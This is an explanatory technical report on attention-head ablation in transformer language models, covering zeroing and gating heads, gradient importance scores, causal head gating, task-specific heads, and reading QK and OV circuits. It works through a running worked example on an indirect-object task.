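# Attention-head ablation as evidence of what a head computes

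## What an attention head computes and what switching it off removes

Attention-head ablation is a method for studying transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. A transformer contains many attention heads, each of which moves information from some positions in a text to others. To learn what one head contributes, a researcher switches it off, usually by multiplying its output by zero, then runs the model again and measures how much worse it does. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe using this change in performance to infer how necessary the head was. Removing one head is easy because the heads in a layer work in parallel, so the others can keep running without it.

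Researchers often infer from "the model copies names badly without this head" that "this head copies names". Whether the measurement supports that inference depends on exactly what setting the head's output to zero removes, which takes a little arithmetic to work out.

### The residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". This sentence comes from a standard test, which *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) uses in a simplified symbolic form.

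The model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. At the start, the vector encodes little more than the token and its place in the text. Every attention head and every feed-forward layer (the transformer's other kind of component, which works on one position at a time) then computes another vector and adds it to this one. The running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to a communication channel because it does no processing, and components affect one another only through what they add to it and read from it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

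Since the stream is a sum, the components' contributions also add up in the logits, apart from a rescaling step that most models apply just before the end. Adhikari demonstrated this by training a small model with one layer, two heads and no feed-forward layers. One head raised the logits of both names in the prompt. The other mostly raised the right name's logit and lowered the wrong one's. Their sum favored the right name, and the model solved the task perfectly. A version with a single head gave each name a probability of about one half.

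### Where a head reads and what it writes

A head's work at position *i* has two parts. It first computes an attention pattern, a set of weights *A<sub>ij</sub>* that sum to one and fix how much the head takes from each position *j* up to and including *i*. To get them, the head multiplies the residual stream at *i* by a query matrix and the stream at *j* by a key matrix. It then takes the dot product of the two results, which is large when they point the same way, and a softmax over all the positions *j* makes the weights sum to one. In the second part, the head multiplies the stream at each position by a value matrix *W<sub>V</sub>*, averages the results using the weights, and multiplies the average by an output matrix *W<sub>O</sub>*:

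$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

Here *x<sub>j</sub>* is the residual stream at position *j*, and *h<sub>i</sub>* is what the head adds to the stream at position *i*. The head's output is the attention pattern times the values times the output matrix. Most code stacks the outputs of a layer's heads and applies one big output matrix to the stack. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to giving each head its own block of the matrix and adding up the results.

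The query and key matrices appear in this equation only inside *A*. Together they form the QK circuit, which determines where the head reads. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes from what it reads. In the sentence about the drink, a useful head might have a QK circuit that puts most of the weight on "Mary" when the current token is the final "to", and an OV circuit that uses the vector at "Mary" to raise the logit for "Mary". With the same attention pattern and a different OV circuit, the head could lower that logit, or pass along only the information that the token is a name.

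Elhage and colleagues illustrate the separation with a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record every attention pattern, then runs again with those patterns frozen. In the attention-only models they study, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because only the OV side remains. They also found a kind of error that follows from the split. In a one-layer model, a single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The attention pattern determines how much the head takes from "keep" when the current word is "in" or "at", but the content it writes depends only on "keep", so the head raises both "mind" and "bay" in either case.

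A head's attention pattern is much easier to inspect than the vector it moves. A plot of the pattern shows which words have large weights, whereas *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes the vector as dense and unconstrained, with no reason for any one of its numbers to match something a person could name. However, a large weight doesn't always mean that the head is moving much information. The weights have to sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to read still has to put its weight somewhere, and Elhage and colleagues note that heads often use certain tokens as a resting place. The value vectors at those tokens are small, so the head may move almost no information from them even when their weights are large.

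### The gate

Ablation puts a number *g*, the gate, in front of the head's output:

$$h_i' = g\,h_i + (1-g)\,r$$

The head's output is unchanged at *g* = 1 and fully replaced by *r* at *g* = 0. The replacement can be an average output or one taken from another input, but the simplest choice is zero, which leaves *g* times *h<sub>i</sub>*. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, used this form with a mask variable of 1 or 0 for each head. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, let the gate take any value between 0 and 1 and fitted the values by gradient descent while keeping the model's own weights fixed. In both cases the gate multiplies the head's output after the head has computed its attention pattern and used it to average the values.

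Suppose the only serious candidates for the next word are "Mary", which is correct, and "John". The logit difference, *d*, is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The probability of "Mary" is then 1/(1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>), and the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, is ln(1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>) nats. Suppose also that the rest of the model leaves the two names tied at *d* = 0, as in Adhikari's single-head model, and that adding one head raises *d* to 2.0.

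| Gate | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |

The head's zero-ablation score is the loss without it minus the loss with it, 0.693 − 0.127 = 0.566 nats. In the middle row, half the head's output gives about two thirds of the improvement, so the loss does not change in proportion to the gate. A score of 0.566 would be strikingly high for a head in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, zeroed each of that model's 144 heads on a task of completing a repeated four-word sequence. The five heads that did the most damage when removed had an average effect of 0.412 nats on fresh examples, while sets of five heads picked at random averaged 0.029.

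What kind of head is it, though? Suppose it puts a weight of 0.8 on "Mary", and its OV circuit would turn a full-weight read of "Mary" into a gain of 2.5 in the logit difference. Then it contributes 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 (taking the other positions to contribute nothing). A head with a diffuse pattern, which puts only 0.2 on "Mary" but has an OV circuit four times as strong, also contributes 2.0. So does a head that never reads "Mary" at all, puts 0.8 on "John", and lowers the logit of whatever name it reads by 2.5. On this prompt all three have a score of 0.566. Turning the gate only partway down does not help, because each head contributes 2.0 × *g* at every setting and so traces the same curve. The algebra leaves no way out:

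$$g\left(W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j\right) = W_O \sum_j (g A_{ij})\, W_V x_j = (g W_O) \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

Shrinking a head's whole output, all its attention weights, or its output matrix by the same factor has the same effect. The score therefore doesn't show whether that effect depends on where the head attends or what it outputs. To tell the three heads apart, a researcher needs to use different prompts, examine the heads' internals, or intervene on only one of these two factors.

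### Direct and total effect

The gate leaves the attention pattern of the head it acts on unchanged, but it can change the patterns of heads in later layers, because they read from the residual stream, which now lacks that head's output. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) use two terms from the study of causation to distinguish the consequences. The total effect of a change is the difference it makes to the output when everything downstream can respond. The direct effect is the difference it makes when every other component keeps its value from the original run, so that the change reaches the output only through the residual stream.

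Ablation measures the total effect. To get the direct effect, a researcher can multiply the head's output by the unembedding matrix, holding the final rescaling fixed, which gives the head's own contribution to the logits. McGrath and colleagues worked with whole layers, but the definitions also apply to single heads. In the example above, no later component responds to the head's removal, so its direct and total effects on the logit difference are both 2.0. In a deep model, the two need not match. A head in an early layer may have little direct effect on the logits but a large total effect, because a later head uses its output.

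### Gates that belong to the model

"Gate" can also mean a component built into the attention layers of some recent models. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared some thirty variants and got the best results by multiplying each head's output, after the attention step, by a number or vector of numbers between 0 and 1. The model computes this gate from the residual stream at the current position, using learned weights, so the gate changes from token to token. The paper won a best-paper award at NeurIPS 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next models use the design. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes another released model with one such number per head.

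A built-in gate sits in the same place in the equation as an experimenter's gate. As *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a built-in gate leaves the softmax unchanged and controls only how strongly each head contributes. The difference is that the rest of the network was trained with the built-in gate in place. In the version of Qiu and colleagues' model with one number per head, the average gate value was 0.172. That is normal for a network trained with the gate, but fixing a gate at 0.172 on a head of GPT-2 would remove most of the head's output from a network trained to have all of it. A low built-in gate value therefore doesn't show that a head is unimportant. The head may be useful on a few tokens and contribute almost nothing on the rest, and *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes output gates as a way for a head to do nothing without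 putting its attention on a filler token. Models with built-in gates also learn different attention patterns. In Qiu and colleagues' comparison, the share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7% to 7.3%.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, gave each head of a translation model one gate, the same for every sentence. They learned the gates while continuing to train the encoder, with a penalty for each head left on. Most gates ended up almost fully open or shut. Their results therefore describe a network that could adapt as heads were switched off, which an ordinary ablation does not allow.

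### Three questions about a head

People conflate whether a head matters, what information it carries, and what rule it follows by calling all three its "role", but the evidence for each is different. The score of 0.566 is evidence only about whether the head matters, for this prompt and with zero as the replacement. The head might carry the identity of "Mary" or a mark against "John".

The rule a head follows is even harder to identify. A head that reads "Mary" could be following "read the name that occurs only once" or "read the second name in the sentence". Both rules give the same pattern here, and they give different patterns only when the prompt begins "When Mary and John went to the store". Adhikari ran a check of this kind on the two-head model, replacing the vectors for all the names with one averaged vector so that the names were indistinguishable to the model. The first head's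 pattern looked the same as before, which suggests that it had been following position.

Where a head attends, how much its removal matters and what it computes are separate questions. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports on two first-layer heads in a transformer for tabular data. Their attention was equally concentrated, yet removing one had a large effect and removing the other had almost none. Nam and colleagues say that their gates identify which heads matter, but not why they matter or what they compute. Huang ranks the possible claims in five levels: correlation, decodability (the information can be extracted), intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. Huang places the five GPT-2 heads at the third level, intervention effect.

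Researchers disagree about how much evidence a claim about a head's role needs, and what kind. Some infer the role from what the model can no longer do when the head is switched off. Others examine attention patterns and query-key weights, because a head's role includes a rule for which positions it reads from, and switching the head off doesn't reveal that rule. A third group considers both kinds of evidence insufficient without an experiment that tests the specific computation and has a result that the proposed role predicts but rival explanations do not.

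## The view that a head's role shows in what breaks without it

A head can attend to exactly the right word while nothing later in the model uses what it copies. Someone who infers roles from attention will wrongly conclude that this head contributes to the answer. Ablation avoids this mistake because the researcher changes one component and leaves the prompt and all the weights alone, so any difference in the output comes from that change. *HydraHead* (2026), which describes a model that keeps full attention for its most important heads and gives the rest a substitute that needs less compute, argues for choosing heads by intervention because only intervention distinguishes "load-bearing heads from correlated bystanders". In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), a search for heads with a suitable attention pattern, in models of about a billion parameters, found heads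 that were mostly attending to the token that marks the start of the text. Ablating the candidates one at a time distinguished these heads from the ones the task relied on.

Ablation also needs only a dataset and a way to score the answers, so researchers can use it without a prior idea of what a head does. To find a head that attends from verbs to their subjects, by contrast, someone has to think of looking for one. Ablation scores every head on the same scale, including heads whose attention patterns nobody can interpret. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) compares it to a knockout experiment in genetics, in which biologists remove a gene and learn about its function from the effects.

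The resulting scores can be tested. If they reflect something stable about the heads, they should hold on fresh examples and predict what happens when a researcher removes more heads. Huang ranked all 144 heads in GPT-2 small by effect on one set of examples, and the ranking had a correlation of 0.974 with the ranking on a second set. Supporters of ablation can also argue that a head's role is just its contribution to what the model can do. "The model needs this head for arithmetic" is a claim about what happens without the head, and removing the head is the most direct way to check it.

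### Removing heads one at a time

Michel and colleagues ran the simplest version of the test on two models. One was an English-to-French translation model whose encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, had six layers of 16 heads. The other was a version of the language model BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They set each head's mask variable to 0 in turn and scored the model again. The translation model scored 36.05 BLEU with all its heads, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. Only 8 of the 96 encoder heads changed the score by a statistically significant amount when removed, and four of those removals raised it. The largest drop from removing any one encoder head was 0.53 BLEU.

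They then repeated the test on each model with a different kind of text. The effects of removing a head on the old and new data correlated above 0.5, and the heads that mattered most on one tended to matter on the other. This is decent evidence that the effects are stable, though a correlation of 0.5 would leave three quarters of the variation unexplained. Most effects were close to zero, so noise may account for much of the unexplained variation.

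In another experiment, Michel and colleagues removed every head in a layer except one. Most layers still worked about as well as before, but doing this to the last layer in which the decoder (the half that writes the translation) attends to the encoder lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that they had used the test set to choose the remaining head and had reduced only one layer at a time. When they chose the head on separate data, the reduction made no significant difference in half of the translation model's layers and in all of BERT's. The objection about reducing one layer at a time still stands, because a single head may be enough only when the other layers keep all of theirs.

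### Estimating the effect from a gradient

Removing each head separately takes one evaluation of the model per head, and large models have thousands of heads. Michel and colleagues therefore used a score that covers all of them with one forward and one backward pass per example:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

Here *L* is the loss, *ξ<sub>h</sub>* is the mask variable (the gate of the previous section), and the average runs over examples *x*. The derivative shows how fast the loss changes as the gate begins to close. If the loss kept changing at that rate until the gate reached zero, the total change would equal the derivative in size, because the gate moves by 1. This is a first-order Taylor approximation to the effect of removing the head.

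The slope at *g* = 1 can be a poor approximation of the effect of removing a head. In the running example, removing the head that adds 2.0 to the logit difference raises the loss by 0.566 nats. With the gate at *g*, the loss is ln(1 + e<sup>−2*g*</sup>), and its slope has magnitude 2/(1 + e<sup>2*g*</sup>). At *g* = 1 that is 0.238, less than half the true increase. The slope steepens as the gate closes, to 0.538 at the halfway point and 1.0 at the end, because when the model gives "Mary" a probability of 88%, the first small reduction raises the loss only a little, and each later one raises it more. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) adds a term for this curvature. In the example, the full second-order term adds 0.210, raising the estimate to 0.448.

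The error may not matter when ranking heads on a single prompt. If the heads don't interact, each head's gradient is the size of its contribution to the logit difference multiplied by the probability of the wrong answer (0.119 here), which is the same for every head. That probability varies across prompts. Suppose a second head adds only 1.0 on a prompt where the rest of the model again leaves the names tied. Removing it raises the loss by 0.380 nats, less than removing the first head does, but its gradient score is higher, at 0.269. The score gives less weight to heads that the model uses on prompts it gets right with confidence.

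Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial, because without it the examples on which a head helps can cancel those on which it hurts. But the absolute value discards the sign, so a head that lowered the logit difference from 0 to −2.0 would score 1.762, over seven times as much as the helpful head, even though removing it would improve the answer. The gradient score therefore measures how sensitive the loss is to a head, and it can't be used to separate the four heads whose removal made translation worse from the four whose removal made it better. Michel and colleagues also rescaled the scores within each layer, so the top head in an unimportant layer can score as high as the top head in an important one.

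Still, the scores predicted fairly well which heads could be removed together. Michel and colleagues removed heads from the lowest score upward, and cut 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's with no noticeable loss. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply. The translation model was most sensitive to losing the heads that attend from the decoder to the encoder. Removing more than 60% of these ruined the translations, while removing 80% of the self-attention heads in either the encoder or the decoder still left a BLEU score of around 30.

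Another reviewer of Michel and colleagues' paper asked why ranking the heads by the measured effect of removing each one worked less well than ranking them by gradient. Noise is a likely reason. For 88 of the 96 encoder heads, removal had no significant effect on BLEU, so the order of those heads was probably close to random. The gradient score is less exposed to this problem because it averages an absolute value for each example, so positive and negative values don't cancel. Measuring heads one at a time also misses what happens when several are removed together, though the gradient score has the same weakness.

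Differences between heads seem to develop during training. In a smaller German-to-English model, Michel and colleagues found that after one or two passes through the training data, the damage grew in proportion to the number of heads removed, regardless of their scores. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85 to 90% of the original BLEU score.

### Letting the model adapt to fewer heads

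Voita and colleagues also studied translation, but they assigned roles before removing any heads. They traced each predicted word back through the network to estimate how much each encoder head contributed to it, then examined the attention patterns of the highest-ranked heads. They called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same relative position, such as the next word, at least 90% of the time. They called it syntactic if it found the word in a given grammatical relation clearly more often than a guess based on distance would. In a model trained on film subtitles, for instance, one head linked verbs to their subjects with 77% accuracy, against 45% for the guess. Each model also had one first-layer head that attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

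That left many heads with no role anyone could name. Voita, in a blog post about the work, asks whether those heads are useless or do equally vital work that is harder to define. The gates were a way to find out. Training penalized open gates, but their number (the L0 norm) changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly. Voita and colleagues got around this by making each gate random during training:

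1. Draw a number between 0 and 1 from a distribution with learnable parameters.
2. Stretch the range slightly, so that it runs from just below 0 to just above 1.
3. Set anything below 0 to exactly 0 and anything above 1 to exactly 1.

The result is called a Hard Concrete distribution. A gate drawn from it has a real chance of being exactly 0, and that chance changes smoothly with the parameters, so gradient descent can adjust it. The training objective adds a penalty for each gate's probability of being open:

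$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i \bigl(1 - P(g_i = 0)\bigr)$$

A larger *λ* closes more gates. Voita and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English-to-Russian model trained on a standard translation dataset, and its BLEU score fell by 0.15. When they removed 44 of the 48 from the subtitle model, the score fell by 0.25. The heads with positional and syntactic roles were removed last, and when 17 heads were left, every role they had identified still had at least one head.

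This is good evidence that the roles mattered, because the penalty doesn't favor heads with readable patterns. But the roles, such as tracking subjects or the previous word, were identified from the attention patterns. The gates alone would have shown only which heads survived.

Voita and colleagues froze the decoder so that it couldn't take over work done by the encoder's heads, but that work could still shift within the encoder. As heads were removed, some roles moved to other heads, and positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. A head in the final four may therefore do work that it didn't do among the original 48. Its survival shows that it was useful to the smaller encoder, but this is weaker evidence about its role in the original model.

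Training with all 144 heads before pruning mattered. A translation model pruned to 26 heads, using gates on all three kinds of attention, scored 28.90 BLEU, while a model trained from scratch with the same 26 heads scored 28.41.

### Fitting the gates in opposite directions

Nam and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed, so the other components couldn't learn to compensate for a head. They adjusted all the gates together to make the correct text as probable as possible. The result is hard to interpret, since a gate that ends near 1 could mean that the head helps, or that it makes no difference and nothing moved the gate.

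Their solution, causal head gating, is to fit the gates under two opposite pressures. A first fit with no pressure gives a shared starting point. From there, one fit adds a small reward for opening gates and produces a set of values *G*<sup>+</sup>, while the other adds a small reward for closing them and produces *G*<sup>−</sup>. The objective in each case is

$$L(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) - \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

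where *y* is the correct text for prompt *x*, σ<sup>−1</sup> is a clipped function that rises with the gate value, and *λ* is positive for *G*<sup>+</sup> and negative for *G*<sup>−</sup>. The pressure is weak enough that a head with a real effect on the task should stay where the first term puts it. Three versions of the head from the running example show how this sorts them.

| Head's effect on the logits | *G*<sup>+</sup> | *G*<sup>−</sup> | Label | Score |
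|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises "Mary" over "John" by 2.0 | near 1 | near 1 | Facilitating | *G*<sup>−</sup> |
| Lowers "Mary" against "John" by 2.0 | near 0 | near 0 | Interfering | 1 − *G*<sup>+</sup> |
| Raises both names equally | near 1 | near 0 | Irrelevant | *G*<sup>+</sup> × (1 − *G*<sup>−</sup>) |

The paper gives two formulas for irrelevance. This report uses the one in the paper's table, which gives a score of 0.90 to a head with *G*<sup>+</sup> = 0.95 and *G*<sup>−</sup> = 0.05. The formula in the paper's text, *G*<sup>−</sup> × (1 − *G*<sup>+</sup>), gives the same head 0.0025, even though the irrelevance label is meant for this kind of head.

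Nam and colleagues applied the method to four models from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics, syntax and commonsense questions. To check the labels, they sorted the heads by each score and switched them off in order, leaving the other gates at their *G*<sup>+</sup> values. Removing facilitating heads made the correct text less probable, removing irrelevant heads changed little, and removing interfering heads made it more probable until none were left. This confirms that the labels predict the effects of removal, though they were tested in a setting close to the one used to assign them.

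A more independent check came from causal mediation analysis, in which a researcher writes pairs of prompts that differ in one chosen respect, copies a head's output from one run into the other, and measures how the answer changes. Nam and colleagues repeated two earlier studies that used this method on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. One looked for heads that carry a task shown by a list of examples, such as "give the opposite of this word", and the other for heads that complete abstract patterns such as ABA. In both, the heads identified by mediation analysis had much higher facilitation scores than the others (*p* below 10<sup>−8</sup> and 10<sup>−15</sup>).

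For that comparison they took each head's highest facilitation score from 10 or 20 fits, which is generous, but they did this for both groups of heads. They expected gating to find the heads that mediation analysis finds, along with many others that it misses, because mediation analysis finds only heads that match a specific hypothesis.

Nam and colleagues needed several fits because a head's label can change from one fit to the next. Over ten fits with different random seeds, 84.0% of heads counted as facilitating or interfering at least once, with a score of 0.5 or more, but few did so every time. On the syntax task, 68% to 73% of the heads in each model were facilitating in at least one fit, but only 0.7% to 1.5% were in all ten. Mathematics was more consistent, with 18% to 38% facilitating in every fit. They conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active, as it would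 if several different sets of heads could each do the task. A label from a single fit therefore describes the head as part of one set that can do the task.

Fitting the gates together can identify components that work in combination, which is an advantage over removing heads one by one. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) uses the method for this reason, adapting it to study why models guess when they should decline to answer. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, used a version of the method to choose about six to eight heads to switch off, which made models less overconfident without lowering their accuracy.

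### Separating one part of a task from another

A facilitating head may be needed for any part of a task. When a model is asked for an antonym after ten examples, it has to work out from the examples that it should give opposites, and then find the opposite of the new word. Ordinary gating can't separate the heads for these two jobs. Nam and colleagues therefore developed a contrastive version that uses two forms of the same task, one with ten examples and the other with an instruction and a single example. They fit one set of gates to keep the loss low on one form and make it high on the other, which should close the heads needed only for the form with high loss.

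They fitted the gates on five of six tasks and tested them on the sixth, holding out each task in turn. Gates fitted to make the model fail with examples reduced its accuracy with examples on the held-out task to zero, while its accuracy with instructions mostly stayed well above zero. Gates fitted to make it fail with instructions showed a similar pattern. When the held-out task was turning singular nouns into plurals, for instance, these gates reduced accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0%, but accuracy with examples only from 98% to 92%. Gates fitted to make the model fail with examples were less precise on this task, reducing accuracy with examples from 98% to 0% and accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%.

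The gates also worked on tasks they had not been fitted to, which supports the claim that the two prompt formats depend partly on different heads. This result is weaker evidence about what those heads do. The fitting only had to make the model fail on lists of examples. Closing heads that infer the task might cause that failure, but so might closing heads that keep track of places in a long list.

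### Damage to one ability and not to others

If removing a head ruins a model's arithmetic, the head may be specialized for arithmetic or the model may need it for everything. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases by defining a task-specific head as one whose removal substantially harms performance on one task but has little effect on unrelated ones. The researchers looked for such heads in six Llama and Qwen models and zeroed the top five for each task. The table shows the resulting percentage-point changes for two of the models. The "general" columns average four tests of language understanding and knowledge.

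| Task | Llama 3.1 8B: task | Llama 3.1 8B: general | Qwen 2.5 7B: task | Qwen 2.5 7B: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | −40.6 | −1.0 | −60.5 | −1.0 |
| Writing code (MBPP) | −11.7 | −0.7 | −34.9 | −3.7 |
| Producing swear words | −80.0 | −0.5 | −61.2 | −0.3 |
| Rhyming | −18.3 | −2.7 | −27.7 | −3.6 |

The damage extended to other tests of the same ability. Removing the five heads that Bair and colleagues identified using word problems lowered the Llama model's score on plain arithmetic by 60.2 points. On word problems, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages did nearly as much damage as replacing them with zero.

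Some of that damage might come from removing any five heads. Bair and colleagues checked by zeroing five random heads in the Llama model, and its score on word problems fell by 5.99 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.82. Removing the chosen heads did about seven times as much damage. Still, word problems seem to be fragile, since the random removals lowered scores on every other task by less than 3 points on average. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses a stricter control for models that handle both images and text. It compares removing the chosen heads with removing the same number of random heads from each of the same layers, and counts only the additional damage as the effect. This also rules out the possibility that removing any heads from those layers would have done as much harm.

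To check that a task isn't simply more fragile than another, neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs task A more than task B, and damage to another area impairs B more than A. If A were simply more fragile, both kinds of damage should hurt it more. In *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to BERT after training it on five tasks at once. They used Michel and colleagues' gradient score to find the top 30% of heads for each task and removed each group in turn.

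Accuracy on every task fell most when the task's own top heads were removed, and far more than when a random 30% were removed. But the differences between groups were sometimes small. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 83.91% with all the heads, 80.68% after random removal and 58.23% without the task's own top heads. It was almost as low, at 59.29%, without the top heads for a question-answering task. The separation was clearer for sorting news by topic, where accuracy was 80.01% without the task's own top heads and at least 86.51% without those of any other task. Li and colleagues also found that specialization was weaker when tasks were more similar, so the first two tasks, which are closely related, may share many of their heads.

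Bair and colleagues also needed a way to find the heads with less computation. An exhaustive search tested the removal of each of the Llama model's 1,024 heads, chose the one whose removal lowered accuracy most, and repeated this until it had five heads, which took 5,120 evaluations. As an alternative, they switched off about 20 randomly chosen heads at a time and recorded the accuracy, doing this 100 times. They then estimated each head's effect from the 100 results using Lasso, a regression method that favors solutions in which most effects are zero. In one comparison, removing the five heads this method found lowered the word-problem score by 48.4 points, against 55.4 for the five found by exhaustive search.

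The regression relies on the assumptions that few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up. The second assumption can fail even in simple cases when effects are measured by loss. If two heads each add 2.0 to the logit difference, removing either raises the loss by 0.109 nats, but removing both raises it by 0.675. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) applies the same kind of regression to 1,152 heads but uses the additive model only to rank them, without assuming that they act independently.

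With 100 evaluations, the method recovered on average only a third of the five heads that ranked highest when Bair and colleagues removed every head individually. They explain that removing two of the heads did most of the damage, about 35 points together, so the order of the rest matters less. Nikankin and colleagues had already singled out those two in a study of arithmetic and found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Bair and colleagues' search found both using only right and wrong answers, which supports searching without a hypothesis, but the earlier study of attention showed which number each one attends to.

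Their other results show how much a head's inferred role depends on which tasks a researcher compares. They call some heads universal. Removing one such head, in the second layer of the Llama model, lowered the mathematics score by 81.3 points, twice the drop on word problems from removing the five math heads. If a researcher had tested only mathematics, it would have looked like the best math head. But removing it also lowered scores by 63.4 points in coding and 37.9 on the general tests. On one coding benchmark, the damaged model answered every problem with a function that checks whether a number is prime.

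In a smaller Llama model, removing a single first-layer head lowered scores on a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to about chance. The model's score on a broad multiple-choice exam also fell, from 60.4% to 23.7%, while its score on word problems barely changed. Bair and colleagues infer that the model uses the head to answer multiple-choice questions about factual knowledge in general. The search for heads needed no hypothesis, but they could draw this conclusion only because they also ran the other tests. From the first test alone, someone might have concluded that the head was specialized for hazardous knowledge.

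### What the authors do not claim

The researchers who developed these methods are careful about what they infer from the scores. Michel and colleagues call a head "redundant given the rest of the model" when removing it changes little, which leaves open what the head would contribute if other heads were missing. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which zeroes groups of heads in models trained to reason, treats a large effect as evidence only that the model needs those heads when the alternative is removing them completely. It describes zeroing as a test of sensitivity and does not claim that it is the right way to estimate what a mechanism does.

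Bair and colleagues describe their task-specific heads as necessary but not sufficient. When they kept those heads and removed most of the others, the model did the task poorly, so the task also depends on other heads. They did not study how the task-specific heads contribute, and they offer the method as a way to find candidates for that study. Nam and colleagues likewise recommend gating for exploration, alongside methods that test a specific hypothesis. They say that even the contrastive version gives limited insight into the underlying mechanism.

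## The view that a role must be read from attention patterns and query-key weights

If the right answer in every test prompt is the second name in the sentence, ablation can't distinguish a head that reads the second name from one that reads the name that occurs only once. Zeroing the heads, taking gradients and fitting gates will each give both heads the same score.

On this view, a computation is a rule from inputs to outputs, including inputs nobody has tried, but ablation measures a head's effect only on a sample of prompts. The head's weights are the same for every prompt, and they determine where the head attends and what it writes for any given residual stream. A researcher who understood them could predict what the head would do on a new prompt without running it. The QK and OV circuits also distinguish the three heads in the running example that share an ablation score of 0.566 nats.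 The QK circuit shows which name a head reads and how strongly, and the OV circuit shows how reading that name affects that name's logit.

Someone who holds this view can still use ablation to find out whether a head matters. But they think a head's role is what it does when it runs, whether or not anything later in the model depends on it.

### One table for reading and one for writing

Elhage and colleagues worked this idea out for models with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers. Leaving position aside, the residual stream that a head reads in such a model holds only the embedding of each token. They could therefore write each circuit as a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

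$$\text{QK: } W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E \qquad\qquad \text{OV: } W_U W_O W_V W_E$$

The embedding matrix *W<sub>E</sub>* turns tokens into vectors, and the unembedding matrix *W<sub>U</sub>* turns vectors into logits. Each entry in the QK table is the pre-softmax attention score between a current token and an earlier one. Each entry in the OV table is the change in a possible next token's logit when the head attends only to a particular earlier token.

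Together the tables give rules of the form "if token A came earlier and token B is current, token C becomes more likely." Some of these rules are oddly specific. Many tokenizers treat "Ralph" as one token when a space comes before it, but split it into "R" and "alph" when there is no space. Elhage and colleagues found heads that, at "R", attend back to the whole name and raise the logit of "alph". A case this rare might have little effect on an ablation score averaged over ordinary text.

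The tables are too large to read through, though. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single head's OV table has some 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression by looking at its weights, where nothing is mysterious but nobody can hold it all in mind.

They therefore looked for a summary, and found one for copying. An eigenvector of the OV table is a weighted mix of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, reading the tokens in the mix raises the logits of those same tokens. Dividing the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their magnitudes gives a number that is 1 when all the eigenvalues are positive and near 0 for a random matrix. Judging by the eigenvalues, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying. This is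 strong evidence but not proof, because a table with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits.

Adhikari's models have a vocabulary of eight tokens, so a person can read their QK and OV tables in full. The tables explain why the single-head model gave each name a probability of about one half. The head's OV table raises the logit of whichever name it attends to, but its QK table gives almost the same score to every token, so the head copies both names equally. Ablation would show that the model needs this head, but not why the head isn't enough. In the two-head model, the first head's OV table is a copying table. The second head's QK table has one large negative eigenvalue, −17.5, which Adhikari interprets as strong suppression of attention to some tokens.

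### How an induction head finds its place

Tables of single tokens are enough only for heads in the first layer, because a head in a later layer also receives the output of earlier heads. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways this can happen. An earlier head's output affects the later head's queries in Q-composition, its keys in K-composition, and its values in V-composition. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, and V-composition changes what information it moves.

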